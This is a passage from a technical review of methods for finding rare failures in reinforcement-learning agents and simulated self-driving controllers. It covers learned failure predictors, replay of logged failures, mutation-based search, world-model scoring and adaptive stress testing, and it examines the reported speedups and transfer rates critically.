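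The gain also depends on how many candidates the tester scores before each run. With 1,000 poses instead of 10,000, the median humanoid search took 173 episodes, and with 100,000 poses it took 11. On driving, the corresponding drop was from 23 episodes to 3. The team did not tune this setting, so the 3,100-fold figure comes from a reasonable first choice and could have been several times higher or lower.

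### Why the savings in time were smaller

On the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours to find one fall, while the guided search took six minutes. This 770-fold speedup is well short of the 3,100-fold reduction in episodes, which seems to be because each guided episode took about 11 seconds, compared with about 2.5 for random testing. Most of the extra time probably went on scoring 10,000 poses before each run. If so, scoring 100,000 poses would make the search slower overall, at around 16 minutes, even though it would need only 11 episodes.

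Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, which raised the time to find the first failure to 76 minutes and reduced the gain to 61-fold. Finding more failures requires no further training, so the gain grows with the number found. At the same speeds, finding ten would take a little over two hours with the predictor and 32 days without it, a gain of about 350-fold.

On driving, searching with the predictor found a crash 27 times faster than random testing did. Training that predictor took about five minutes, so random testing must have found a crash in two to three hours, and the predictor could not have saved much more time than that.

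Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind article for a wider audience, that the method could detect in minutes failures that would otherwise take days to find. This is true of the humanoid search once the predictor has been trained. Finding the first failure takes over an hour if training time is included.

For risk estimation, Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes each method needed for a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three. The driving task took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it, and the humanoid task took 15,000 with it and 510,000 without it.

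| Gain over random testing | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Failure search, in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Failure search, in time, including predictor training | 27-fold | 61-fold |
| Risk estimation, in episodes | 14-fold | 34-fold |

The guided method's gain over random testing is much smaller for risk estimation because the method has to cover all the failures rather than find one. Random testing needs one failure to complete a search, and an estimate of this precision takes enough episodes to expect about five. On the humanoid, random testing therefore needs less than five times as many episodes for an estimate as for a search (510,000 instead of 110,000), while the guided method needs about 450 times as many (15,000 instead of 33).

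In a guided search, the tester runs only the top-scoring pose in each set of 10,000. To estimate the risk, the tester must also run poses with middling and low scores. The agent falls less often from these poses, and each fall counts for more in the estimate, so the estimate needs many more runs to become stable.

The time spent training the predictor matters much less here than it did in the search. Running 15,000 episodes at 2.5 seconds each takes about ten hours. Adding 70 minutes for training would reduce the gain only from 34-fold to about 31-fold, not counting the time to score the poses that the sampling procedure rejects.

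### Replaying old failures

The predictor might just have memorised the conditions that caused earlier failures. If so, testers could re-run those conditions without training a predictor. Uesato and colleagues tried this by running the finished agent on the conditions where it had failed during training. They started with failures from the copy of the agent with the least noise in its actions, then moved to progressively noisier copies, taking each copy's most recent failures first. Ordering the failures by recency alone worked slightly worse.

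On the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, and random testing took 11 times as many. Old failures had a transfer rate of about 0.01% and a lift of about 11. Replay's highest figure was 220,000 episodes, more than random testing needed for any of the five agents. For one agent, replay found no failures.

In the driving task, replaying the tracks that agents had failed on in training revealed no failures, because all five agents had since learned to handle them. Testers using the predictor, which was trained only on the training log, still found a crash in about five episodes.

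The predictor needed 300 times fewer episodes than replay to find falls by the median humanoid agent. Most of the gain therefore came from generalising from old failures to similar new conditions. The experiment is strong evidence that the kinds of conditions that are dangerous carry over from one version of an agent to the next, but weak evidence that individual failures do.

Chance is one likely reason for the difference. Suppose an earlier agent falls 20% of the time from a dangerous 0.5% of poses, and 1% of the time from the rest because of the noise in its actions. The other poses are so much more numerous that only about 9% of its recorded falls come from the dangerous region. Replay therefore starts about 9% of its runs there, which gives a lift of about 18 if the finished agent falls only from that region. A predictor that compares the failure rates of neighbouring poses can identify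 the region and start every run there, for a lift of 200.

Another possible reason is that the agent kept training after each recorded failure and learned to cope with those exact conditions while still failing on others nearby. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, raise both possibilities and use the DeepMind method as the baseline for their own. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, re-ran logged conditions on the final agents in three other tasks, and 2.0%, 7.9% and 10.0% of the outcomes changed. The replay results do not show how much of the difference came from chance and how much from further training.

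### Choosing the most reliable of 50 agents

A developer may need to decide which version of an agent to release. To study this choice, Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid agent at regular intervals during training. They then tried to pick the most reliable version by estimating the failure rate of each, first with random testing and then with the predictor.

In the median of five attempts, choosing a version by random testing gave an agent that fell about once in 30,000 episodes, and choosing with the predictor gave one that fell about once in 100,000. The worst of the five choices made with the predictor was better than the best of the five made by random testing. The last version fell about once in 50,000 episodes, so a developer would have done better to release it than to choose a version by random testing.

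Random testing did badly because many of the versions failed too rarely to be told apart. Uesato and colleagues report that it left many of them about equally likely to be chosen, while the predictor quickly ruled out the worst. If a tester splits 500,000 episodes equally among 50 agents, each gets 10,000. An agent that falls once in 50,000 episodes has an 82% chance of never falling in its 10,000, so it will usually look as good as an agent that never falls.

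The team also found that reliability did not rise steadily during training. They suggest this is because the agents themselves learned from random episodes. Late in training an agent almost never falls, so it gets little practice at avoiding falls, and an update that makes falls more likely may not visibly change its average reward.

Some of the apparent changes in reliability may be due to chance, however. The team measured each version's true failure rate with 160,000 random episodes, which took 231 days of processor time for all 50 versions. A version that falls once in 50,000 episodes would fall about three times on average in such a test, but it would fall once or not at all 17% of the time and six times or more 10% of the time. Two equally reliable versions could therefore appear to differ by a factor of six.

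Two versions never fell during the measurement, but by the rule of three this shows only that they fall less than about once in 53,000 episodes. The team assumed a rate of one in 160,000 for both, and noted that measurement noise could also hide which version is truly the best. The evidence that choosing versions with the predictor works better than random testing is fairly strong, because the result was the same in all five attempts. The claim that the versions chosen this way are twice as reliable as the last one is less certain, because a rate of one in 100,000 corresponds to only one or two falls in the measurement.

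Uneven reliability has little effect on the search for failures, because a predictor can still rank the poses correctly when its estimate of a version's overall fragility is wrong.

For the humanoid failure search, Uesato and colleagues tested the version of each agent that the predictor had rated most reliable. This was not always the last version, so part of the log could come from later versions than the one tested. The selection may also have made the predictor's task harder. A version can get a good rating because it rarely falls, or because it falls from poses that the predictor rates as safe. Choosing the best-rated version favours both kinds, and failures of the second kind are the hardest to find with the predictor.

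### Whether the predictor found every kind of failure

Uesato and colleagues take their steady risk estimates as a sign that the predictor missed no major kind of failure. Most of the estimates did come close to the failure rate they had measured with random testing.

Their results support a limited version of this claim. The guided estimates were more reliable than random ones even when the team accepted only estimates within a factor of two of the true rate. If the predictor had regularly missed more than half of the total risk, most estimates would have been too low to meet this standard. But it could have missed a kind of failure that made up a fifth of the risk, because an estimate of 80% of the true rate would still be well within that range.

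Testers who have failures from random testing can check more directly by looking up the predictor's score for each one. The predictor would have missed any failure with a very low score. The median humanoid agent fell about 45 times in 5 million random episodes. If all 45 falls had high scores, the rule of three would put the missed failures below about 7% of the total risk. But at 2.5 seconds each, those 5 million episodes would take about 145 days of processor time. For an agent that fails once in 100 million episodes, even the less precise factor-of-three check would take nearly 40 years.

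When a developer repairs the agent, it could develop failures unlike those of earlier versions, which the predictor cannot be expected to find. In the workshop version of the paper, Uesato and colleagues suggest adding the failures found by a search to the agent's training. This repair should make the agent safe in many of the regions that were dangerous according to the old log, but it might create new weaknesses elsewhere. Testers would then need to train a new predictor on records from after the repair.

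If a search finds no failures, the agent may be safe or the predictor may be directing the search to the wrong places. Kohli and colleagues warn that testing by searching for counterexamples often makes a system look more dependable than it is, and that a weak search gives a false sense of security. They add that no amount of testing can formally guarantee how a system will behave.

### Limits of the experiment

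The study covers two simulated tasks. In both, the testers could start the agent from any condition they chose, the simulator detected failures automatically, and the same simulator was used to produce the training log and to run the tests. The results therefore do not show whether the failures would occur in a physical car or robot.

The conditions also took few numbers to describe. A track needed twelve, and a pose needed little more than the positions of the body's joints. A log of 200,000 episodes can therefore include examples similar to most new conditions. A conversation or a street scene with traffic takes far more numbers, so even the nearest examples in the log may be quite different from the new case. A predictor that relies on neighbours would then have less relevant data.

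Each predictor learned from the training run of the agent it was used to test. The earlier versions in the log therefore had the same network design and reward as the target, which had developed from them through small updates. This is the most favourable case for a proxy. The experiment did not test whether a log from one training run can predict the failures of an agent from another, even one trained on the same task.

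## Later experiments that retest the link between weak and strong agents

After 2018, other researchers tested the same idea on new agents. They still used the training log to predict where the finished agent would fail, but they changed how they searched the predictor and what it learned from the log. One group also re-ran thousands of logged conditions on the finished agents, which directly measures how many old failures carry over.

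### Searching by mutation

Biagiola and Tonella built a tool called Indago that alters conditions to make them more dangerous, whereas the 2018 method only ranks random ones. Indago uses a kind of search called *hill climbing*. It starts from one condition, makes several altered copies, scores each copy with the failure predictor, and moves to the copy with the highest score. It repeats this until its time runs out. The testers run the target on the result only after the search ends.

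Indago can alter a condition at random, or it can use the predictor's gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if each number in the condition changed slightly. With the gradient, it alters the number that has the largest effect, in the direction that raises the predicted chance of failure. For example, an agent that has learned to park in a spot where it once failed may fail again if the car starts out facing away from the spot, because the manoeuvre is harder.

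Indago can also use a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of conditions, combines parts of the best ones and alters the combinations. Both kinds of search can start from random conditions or from failures in the training log.

Biagiola and Tonella tested three agents. The first parked a car, and 24 numbers described the target spot, the car's starting position and heading, and which of 20 spots were occupied. The second made a humanoid walk from a starting pose close to a standard one, described by 47 joint positions and velocities. The third used camera images to drive around a track in the DonkeyCar simulator. Twelve commands, such as a left curve of a certain length, described the track. Each agent trained until it had succeeded in 100 episodes in a row.

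Every method had 5 seconds to propose a condition for parking and the humanoid, and 30 seconds for driving. Each run produced 100 conditions, and Biagiola and Tonella repeated each run ten times. Chance affects the outcome in the humanoid and driving simulators, so they tested each condition ten times in those two and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed more than half the time. The whole comparison took 210,000 simulations.

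| Average failures found per run | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 method | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Hill climbing from random conditions | 6 | 4 | 2 |

All three Indago searches in the table used the gradient. Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing from old failures, which they say finds 50% more failures than the 2018 method, based on averages of about nine and six across the three tasks. The two methods tied on parking. On driving, the difference was statistically significant and large, and several versions of Indago also did significantly better on the humanoid.

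Part of the gain probably came from producing candidates faster. A valid track cannot cross itself and must have at least three curves, one of them sharp, so drawing tracks at random wastes much of the 30 seconds on invalid ones. Altering a track that already meets the rules is quicker. In parking, which has few such rules, the 2018 method could score plenty of candidates in the time allowed.

Hill climbing also found more varied failures. Biagiola and Tonella grouped all the failures by similar conditions and, separately, by similar behaviour. On average, the recommended search reached 78% more of the condition groups than the 2018 method and 74% more of the behaviour groups. In driving, the genetic algorithm found almost four times as many failures as hill climbing, but most of them were alike. On a scale where 100% means that failures are spread evenly over the behaviour groups, the genetic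 algorithm scored 13% and hill climbing scored 87%.

A search that alters conditions could produce conditions that no agent can handle. To check for this, Biagiola and Tonella trained the agents further on the failures the search had found, and the agents learned to succeed.

### How much the search depends on old failures

Hill climbing from random conditions found an average of four failures per run, fewer than the 2018 method. The advantage of the recommended search therefore depends on starting from old failures that still point to weaknesses in the finished agent.

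Biagiola and Tonella also replayed the old failures unchanged. Replay triggered 31 failures on parking, more than either of the recommended searches. It triggered 13 on driving, about as many as hill climbing, whereas in the 2018 experiment it had found no driving failures. It triggered one on the humanoid, no better than random testing.

The replayed failures and the new ones tended to fall into different groups. With hill climbing, the groups were on average about as mixed as an 80/20 split between the two methods. Biagiola and Tonella therefore advise developers to use both methods.

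The researchers then made the old failures less useful by training new agents in easier settings, for instance with no parked cars in the way. After they discarded the first 30% of each log, only 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures remained. Replay now found an average of one failure on parking and one on the humanoid, the same as random testing. On driving, replay found an average of two failures and random testing found none.

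With so few failures to learn from, they trained a predictor on how close each episode had come to failure. They measured this by how near the humanoid's body came to the height that counts as a fall, and by how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. With this predictor, hill climbing from random conditions found 12 failures on the humanoid and 10 on driving, compared with about three on each with an ordinary pass-or-fail predictor.

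A log can be useful even when the failures in it no longer occur, because near misses also show which conditions are difficult. But testers need a good measure of closeness to failure. In the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella used episode length, though an episode can be long just because the car starts far from its spot. The search found three failures with either predictor.

### Searching for different kinds of failure

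Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a second goal to Indago's search. Indago-Nexus looks for conditions that have a high predicted chance of failure and differ from those it has already chosen. These goals can conflict, so the search keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both. In the version they compared with Indago, it then picks the candidate with the best balance between the two goals.

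They ran Indago-Nexus and Indago 50 times on the same three tasks, using Indago's genetic algorithm for both, and grouped the failures by the agent's behaviour. On parking, Indago-Nexus found a median of seven kinds of failure compared with five for Indago, although Indago-Nexus found fewer failures overall (10 compared with 14.5). On driving, it found 5.5 kinds compared with three. On the humanoid, both found a median of one kind.

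Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus found its first failure up to 67% sooner, but this evidence is weaker. Indago's times were almost identical from run to run, and the middle half of its parking times differed by only about 0.02%. This suggests that the times were determined by a fixed search time rather than by how hard the failures were to find. Bartlett and colleagues also ran a few of the driving tests on a second computer, which finished considerably faster.

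### Predicting the whole episode

The predictors described so far learn one thing from each episode, usually whether it ended in failure. But a training log can also record what the agent observed and did at every step. Xu and colleagues' DreamTest uses these records to train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold. DreamTest scores a condition as follows.

1. The model turns the condition into an internal description of the starting state.
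2. It predicts the agent's next action, which it has learned to imitate from the log.
3. It updates the internal state, including a random draw so that repeated simulations can differ.
4. It predicts dₜ, the probability that the episode ends at this step, and yₜ, the probability that an episode ending here is a failure.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

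The probability that the episode ends at step t is the probability that it has lasted that long multiplied by dₜ. The score of one simulated episode is therefore

s = Σ (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) dₜ yₜ.

For example, suppose an episode lasts at most three steps. It ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability 0.5 if it is still running, and otherwise at the third, so the three endings have probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If the predicted chances of failure at those steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045, or about 0.43. DreamTest averages this score over several simulated episodes, without running the target or the real simulator.

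Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five predictors that use only the condition, including Indago's. They ranked conditions by predicted risk and averaged precision, the share of flagged conditions that fail, over every possible cut-off. A random ranking's score equals the failure rate, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Average precision on the finished agent | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
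|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Best of the other five predictors | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |

DreamTest scored 97% higher than the best of the others on parking, 39% higher on driving and 12% higher on the humanoid, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls, so simulating the episode adds little. When they kept the trained model but removed the simulated steps, the humanoid score barely changed, while the driving score fell by more than half.

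DreamTest still had trouble predicting failures for parking spots that never appeared as targets in the log. It ranked a failing condition above a passing one 63% of the time for these spots, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 82% for conditions like those in the log.

Xu and colleagues tested whether better predictions lead to finding more failures. They paired each predictor with three kinds of search: ranking, hill climbing and a genetic algorithm. They used each pair to propose 50 conditions and counted only failures that did not match one in the log. Averaging the scores of ten separately trained world models worked best.

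| New failures per 50 conditions | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best search using another predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best search using DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gain | 29% | 22% | 79% |

Over ten runs, the gains on parking and driving were statistically significant, but the gain on the humanoid was not (p = 0.10). The comparison also pairs each predictor with its best search, which a tester would not know in advance. DreamTest did best with hill climbing on parking and with ranking on driving. With the genetic algorithm, it found 3.8 new driving failures, fewer than some of the simpler predictors.

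### Re-running the log on the finished agent

A log records whether the agent failed while it was still learning. Xu and colleagues call this label *stale* if the finished agent would get a different result.

On parking, they re-ran 4,547 logged conditions on the finished agent, and 71 changed from failure to pass and 20 from pass to failure. These 91 changes are only 2% of the conditions, but nearly all conditions pass both times, so the changes are a much larger share of the failures.

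We need the number of recorded failures to work out that share. Xu and colleagues report failure rates of 2.6% in the log and 1.4% for the finished agent. If the log contained H failures among these conditions, the finished agent failed on H − 71 + 20 = H − 51 conditions. Only H = 116 makes both rates round to the published figures.

The finished agent still failed on 45 of the 116 conditions recorded as failures, a transfer rate of 39%. It failed on 65 conditions in total, or 1.43% of those re-run. The lift, which is the transfer rate divided by this overall failure rate, is therefore 27. The log had listed 20 of these 65 conditions (31%) as passes.

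The same calculation gives 741 recorded failures for the humanoid and 595 or 596 for driving.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failures in the log | 116 | 741 | about 595 |
| Changed from failure to pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Changed from pass to failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Transfer rate | 39% | 41% | 62% |
| Finished agent's failure rate | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
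| Lift | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| Current failures marked as passes | 31% | 57% | 44% |

Most of the recorded parking failures were spurious, but a tester who replayed them would need only about 2.6 runs to find a failure, compared with 70 when choosing from the whole set at random. Driving had the highest transfer rate but the lowest lift, because its agent fails so often. Even if every recorded driving failure had transferred, the lift would have been only about 8.

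The driving lift also depends on which tracks testers compare with. Random testing on new random tracks found fewer than one new failure in 50 runs, far below the 12.8% failure rate on the logged tracks, which were apparently harder. Measured against new tracks, the lift is more than 30.

A tester who only replayed old failures would miss from a third to more than half of the current ones, though a predictor might still find many of those missed.

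### Separating change from chance

Xu and colleagues ran each condition once, so some labels may have changed by chance. Chance matters most for the humanoid, where almost as many conditions changed from pass to failure as from failure to pass. Even an agent that had stopped learning could produce roughly these numbers. For example, if 17% of poses were dangerous and the agent fell from each of them about 41% of the time, about 7% of runs would end in a fall, and only 41% of those falls would recur in a second run.

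Biagiola and Tonella's results also suggest that chance plays a large part. They counted a test of the humanoid as a failure only if the agent fell in more than half of ten runs. By this standard, replaying old falls was no better than random testing. Their agent came from a different training run, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the parking results. Failures fell from 116 to 65, and more than three times as many conditions improved as got worse. Biagiola and Tonella ran each parking condition only once because the parking simulator, unlike the other two, gives the same result each time. Most of the change therefore probably came from further training or from the random actions agents take while they learn.

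Testers could separate the two causes by running the finished agent twice on the same conditions. If as many results changed between those two runs as between the log and the finished agent, chance alone could explain the stale labels.

### How stale labels and replays inflate results

Researchers often hold out part of a training log to measure a predictor's accuracy. If the labels are stale, the predictor gets credit for predicting failures that the finished agent no longer has. A predictor that picked out exactly the 116 recorded parking failures would have perfect precision on the log, but only 39% of those conditions would make the finished agent fail.

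The effect was smaller in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The old labels exaggerated DreamTest's advantage over the best other predictor in all three tasks. Its average precision was 111% higher on parking, 18% higher on the humanoid and 49% higher on driving with the old labels, and 97%, 12% and 39% higher with the new ones.

DreamTest also ranked the finished agent's failures nearly as well as it had ranked the old ones. On parking, it ranked a failing condition above a passing one 83% of the time by the old labels and 82% by the new ones, even though 61% of the old failures had disappeared. On the other two tasks, this rate fell by less than one percentage point. This supports the 2018 conclusion that dangerous kinds of conditions carry over more reliably than individual failures.

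Replays can distort results much more. A search that starts from old failures may return them unchanged, and earlier studies counted these copies as successes. With DreamTest and the genetic algorithm, the driving agent failed on an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tracks, but 33 of those were exact copies from the log and 3.8 were new. When DreamTest ranked freshly drawn tracks instead, it found 12.2 new failures. Counting the copies would make the genetic algorithm look about three times as good as ranking, although it found less than a third as many new failures.

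The same problem could affect Indago's results. Its most successful searches started from old failures, so the 42 driving failures its genetic algorithm found may include copies. When Xu and colleagues excluded copies on the parking task, Indago's predictor with a genetic algorithm found about as many new failures as Indago-Nexus (5.4 and 5.7 per 50 conditions).

Xu and colleagues treated two conditions as the same only if all their numbers matched to four decimal places, so a track with a very slightly different curve could count as new even after exact copies were excluded. They therefore also grouped the new failures by the agent's behaviour, trying every number of groups from 2 to 40. DreamTest reached the most groups in most comparisons, but the 3.8 new driving failures from its genetic algorithm covered only 1.1 groups on average, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

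### Savings once training time is included

Training a single world model for driving takes about an hour. Ranking candidates and running the target on the best 50 takes another 25 to 30 minutes, or roughly half a minute per run. A single model found 7.7 new driving failures per 50 runs, while random testing found at most 0.7. Random testing would therefore need at least 550 runs, or about four and a half hours, to find as many. The single model needed at most an eleventh of those runs and, including training, about a third of the time.

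Averaging ten models raises the number of new failures to 12.2, but training them one after another takes about ten hours. Random testing could find that many in a little over seven hours if its true rate were 0.7 failures per 50 runs. The extra models would then save time only if testers trained them in parallel or used them for more than one batch.

These agents also fail far more often than the 2018 humanoid agents. The humanoid that Xu and colleagues tested fell in 6.6% of logged conditions, while the median 2018 agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The newer studies add support from more tasks for the link between earlier and later versions of an agent, but they do not repeat the test on very rare failures, where a proxy would be most useful.

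### Failures shared by different agents

In all these experiments, the log came from the target's own training. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, studied whether different agents share failures. The agents had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze seen from a first-person view. Agents of this kind had recently matched human performance on average.

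Ruderman and colleagues started with ordinary mazes and altered them, using the agent's performance to guide the search. They found mazes in which the agent never reached the goal, some of them surprisingly simple. They report that these failures carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different network designs. Agents with different designs cannot be two stages of one training run, so failures can transfer without a shared training history. The failures may have transferred because the agents' training mazes had the same gaps.

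Unlike Indago, this search ran the agent itself at every step. Biagiola and Tonella point out that this takes too much computation in environments more complex than mazes. But if failures transfer between designs, testers could run the search on a small agent and try the resulting mazes on a larger one.

Biagiola and Tonella note that the altered mazes could not have occurred in training. Agents might do badly on any maze so unlike the ones they learned from, whether or not another agent had failed there. To judge how much another agent's failures help find the target's, testers need to compare against the target's failure rate on mazes altered at random by the same amount. If the target will only ever meet mazes like those in training, failures on the altered ones don't count toward its failure rate in use.

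## Experiments that carry failures from simple to detailed simulators

The experiments in this section change the simulator, whereas the earlier ones changed the agent. Researchers look for crashes in a simple simulator and then try to reproduce them in a detailed one. The target is the agent in the detailed simulator, and the proxy is usually the same agent in the simple one.

### Adaptive stress testing

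Koren and colleagues search for crashes with *adaptive stress testing*, which looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Developers learn more from a crash that follows from ordinary behaviour than from one that needs a pedestrian to jump in front of the car. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) explain the method using the example of a car approaching a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses.

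A second learning agent, the *solver*, controls what happens around the car. At each time step it chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors are in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. The car reacts as it normally would. The simulator then outputs whether the two have collided and how likely the solver's choices were. The solver learns by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

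- log P(a | s) for each step without a collision, where P(a | s) is the probability of the chosen events a in the current state s
- 0 for a collision, which ends the episode
- −∞ if time runs out without a collision.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in a collision. Suppose one crash requires nine events with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.001, while another requires ten events with a probability of 0.3 each. Their total rewards are about −13.1 and −12.0, so the solver ranks the second higher, and it is about three times as likely.

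Koren and Kochenderfer replace the infinite penalty with a large fixed penalty plus an amount that grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian, so the solver can learn which failed attempts came close. Their solver is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of its earlier choices. It therefore doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, which can be hard to extract from a large commercial program.

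### Working backwards from a crash

The solver may need thousands of episodes to learn, which is often too many to run in a detailed simulator. Koren and colleagues therefore train it in a simple simulator first. They then use the *backward algorithm*, which other researchers had developed to learn a difficult video game from a single demonstration. Koren and colleagues use a crash from the simple simulator as the demonstration.

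1. Train the solver in the simple simulator until it causes a crash, and record the events.
2. Replay those events in the detailed simulator. The car may no longer crash, but the replay provides a series of states from which to start new episodes.
3. Start ten steps before the end of the replay and train the solver to cause a crash from there.
4. When a batch of episodes includes a crash, move the starting point back four steps. If a set amount of training produces no crash, move it back anyway.
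5. Reject the candidate as spurious after five consecutive moves without a crash. Otherwise, continue until the solver can cause a crash from the original starting point.

The solver can depart from the recorded events, so it can find a real crash that differs slightly from the one in the simple simulator. Rejecting a spurious crash is often quick because the first episodes are short. In most of the case studies, a full episode had 50 steps, so an episode that starts ten steps from the end takes a fifth of the computation of a full one.

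The original algorithm moved the starting point only after the learner had matched the demonstration. Koren and colleagues relaxed this rule because the solver sometimes failed to cause crashes early in training but succeeded later. Their limit of five moves gives the solver time to recover, but it also means spending more steps in the detailed simulator on crashes that turn out to be spurious.

### What the case studies found

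The car in these studies follows simple rules. It ignores a pedestrian outside the street and treats a pedestrian in the street as a vehicle ahead. In most of the studies, it starts 55 metres from the crosswalk, travelling at 25 miles per hour.

Three case studies use the simplifications described earlier: a longer time step, rounded numbers, and no filter (or *tracker*) to smooth the car's measurements. The fourth uses the detailed simulator from those three as its simple one, and its detailed simulator has a perception system that maps the surroundings from 30 simulated laser beams. The fifth uses DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA.

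Koren and colleagues either trained a new solver in the detailed simulator or continued training the one from the simple simulator. They compared both with a direct search, which used adaptive stress testing in the detailed simulator from the start.

| Difference between simulators | Simple steps | Detailed steps, new solver | Detailed steps, reused solver | Detailed steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
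| Time step | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounding | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |
| DriveSim | 265,450 | 4,060 | not reported | not run |

The better version needed 34% as many detailed steps as the direct search in the time-step study, 6.1% in the rounding and tracker studies, and 4.7% in the perception study. The crashes it found were also more likely than those the direct search found, according to the simulator's probabilities.

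Koren and colleagues report no repeated runs, so each figure appears to come from a single search, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot by chance. The first three studies seem to share the same detailed simulator, and their direct searches took similar numbers of steps, so those baselines may be fairly stable. The backward algorithm's results have no similar check. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 21-fold reduction in the perception study, but it could explain more of the threefold reduction in the time-step study.

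The results also cover only one successful candidate in each study, so they give no transfer rate and omit the steps in the detailed simulator that testers would use on spurious crashes. These crashes were not especially hard to find either, since a direct search of 44,800 steps is only about 900 full episodes.

### When the simple steps pay for themselves

By the break-even rule, the method saves computation only if the simple steps take less computation in total than the detailed steps they save. In the tracker study, 112,000 simple steps saved 42,050 detailed ones, so a simple step must take less than about 38% of the computation of a detailed step.

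| Case study | Break-even cost of a simple step, reused solver | Break-even cost, new solver |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 116% of a detailed step | 98% |
| Rounding | 77% | 59% |
| Tracker | 38% | 23% |
| Perception | not possible | 129% |

The method in the perception study and the better time-step search would save compute over direct search even if simple and detailed steps took the same amount. In the time-step study they probably did, since the two versions of the simulator differed mainly in how much time each step covered. Counting both kinds of step equally, the search with a reused solver took 40,830 steps, only 9% fewer than the direct search, and the search with a new solver took slightly more than the direct search.

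Rounding numbers saves almost no computation either, so the rounding study probably used more computation than its direct search, with about 60,000 steps compared with 46,800. Koren and colleagues chose rounding to imitate differences in physics between simulators, but a simulator with simpler physics could run much faster.

The DriveSim experiment is closer to the intended use. Its 4,060 detailed steps took ten hours, or about nine seconds each. If a direct search had needed 44,800 steps, as in the tracker study, it would have run for four and a half days. Searching the simple simulator first would have saved time overall if each of its 265,450 steps took less than about 1.4 seconds, which should be easy for a simulation of one car and one pedestrian. Nobody ran the direct search, so the time saved is an estimate.

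### When a reused solver finds nothing

Reusing the solver gave the largest savings but was less reliable. In several of Koren and colleagues' cases, a reused solver found no crash but a new one did. They suggest that the reused solver had settled on a narrow range of actions and no longer explored enough. In the perception study they could not reuse the solver because the two simulators needed different numbers of inputs from it.

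They recommend trying the reused solver first and starting again with a new one if it fails. A tester who follows this advice sometimes has to run both, and the table leaves out the failed attempts.

Starting from crashes found in the simple simulator can also steer the search away from crashes that occur only in the detailed one. Koren and colleagues hope that most failures in the detailed simulator have a counterpart in the simple one, but they did not measure how many do. They warn that testers who used the method to calculate a total probability of failure could severely underestimate the risk because of this bias.

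### Choosing a simulator for each test

The backward algorithm finishes its work in the simple simulator before it moves to the detailed one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, instead choose a simulator for every test. Their program measures how far each run stayed from breaking a safety rule. This margin, ρ, is negative if the run broke the rule. A Gaussian process then predicts the margin for untested conditions, using the assumption that

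ρ_detailed(x) = η ρ_simple(x) + gap(x),

where η is a constant and gap(x) is a second Gaussian process that learns the remaining difference. If the gap is small and predictable, a simple test reveals almost as much as a detailed one.

For each condition and simulator, the program estimates how much information a test would give about which condition causes the worst failure. It divides this estimate by the computing time the test needs and runs the test with the highest ratio. For example, it would choose a simple test that gives one unit of information in one minute over a detailed test that gives three units in five minutes.

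Shahrooei and colleagues tried this on three standard control problems, which were balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a steep hill and landing a spacecraft. The simple simulators had noisy sensors or rounded measurements. Averaged over 15 random seeds, the method ran 10% to 24% fewer detailed tests than the same kind of search using only the detailed simulator. They assumed that a detailed test took five times as much computation as a simple one, so moving 24% of the tests to the simple simulator would save 19% of the computation.

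In a later study, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri measured how long the simulators took to run instead of assuming a figure. They also used the detailed simulator to confirm failures found in simpler ones, and tried adding a third simulator of medium detail. The results are averages over 750 searches of 200 tests each.

| Task | Cost of a detailed test, in simple tests | Tests run in the detailed simulator, with two simulators | Saving in cost per confirmed failure |
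|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 20.8 | 23% | 32–50% |
| Spacecraft landing | 4.5 | 27% | 65–69% |
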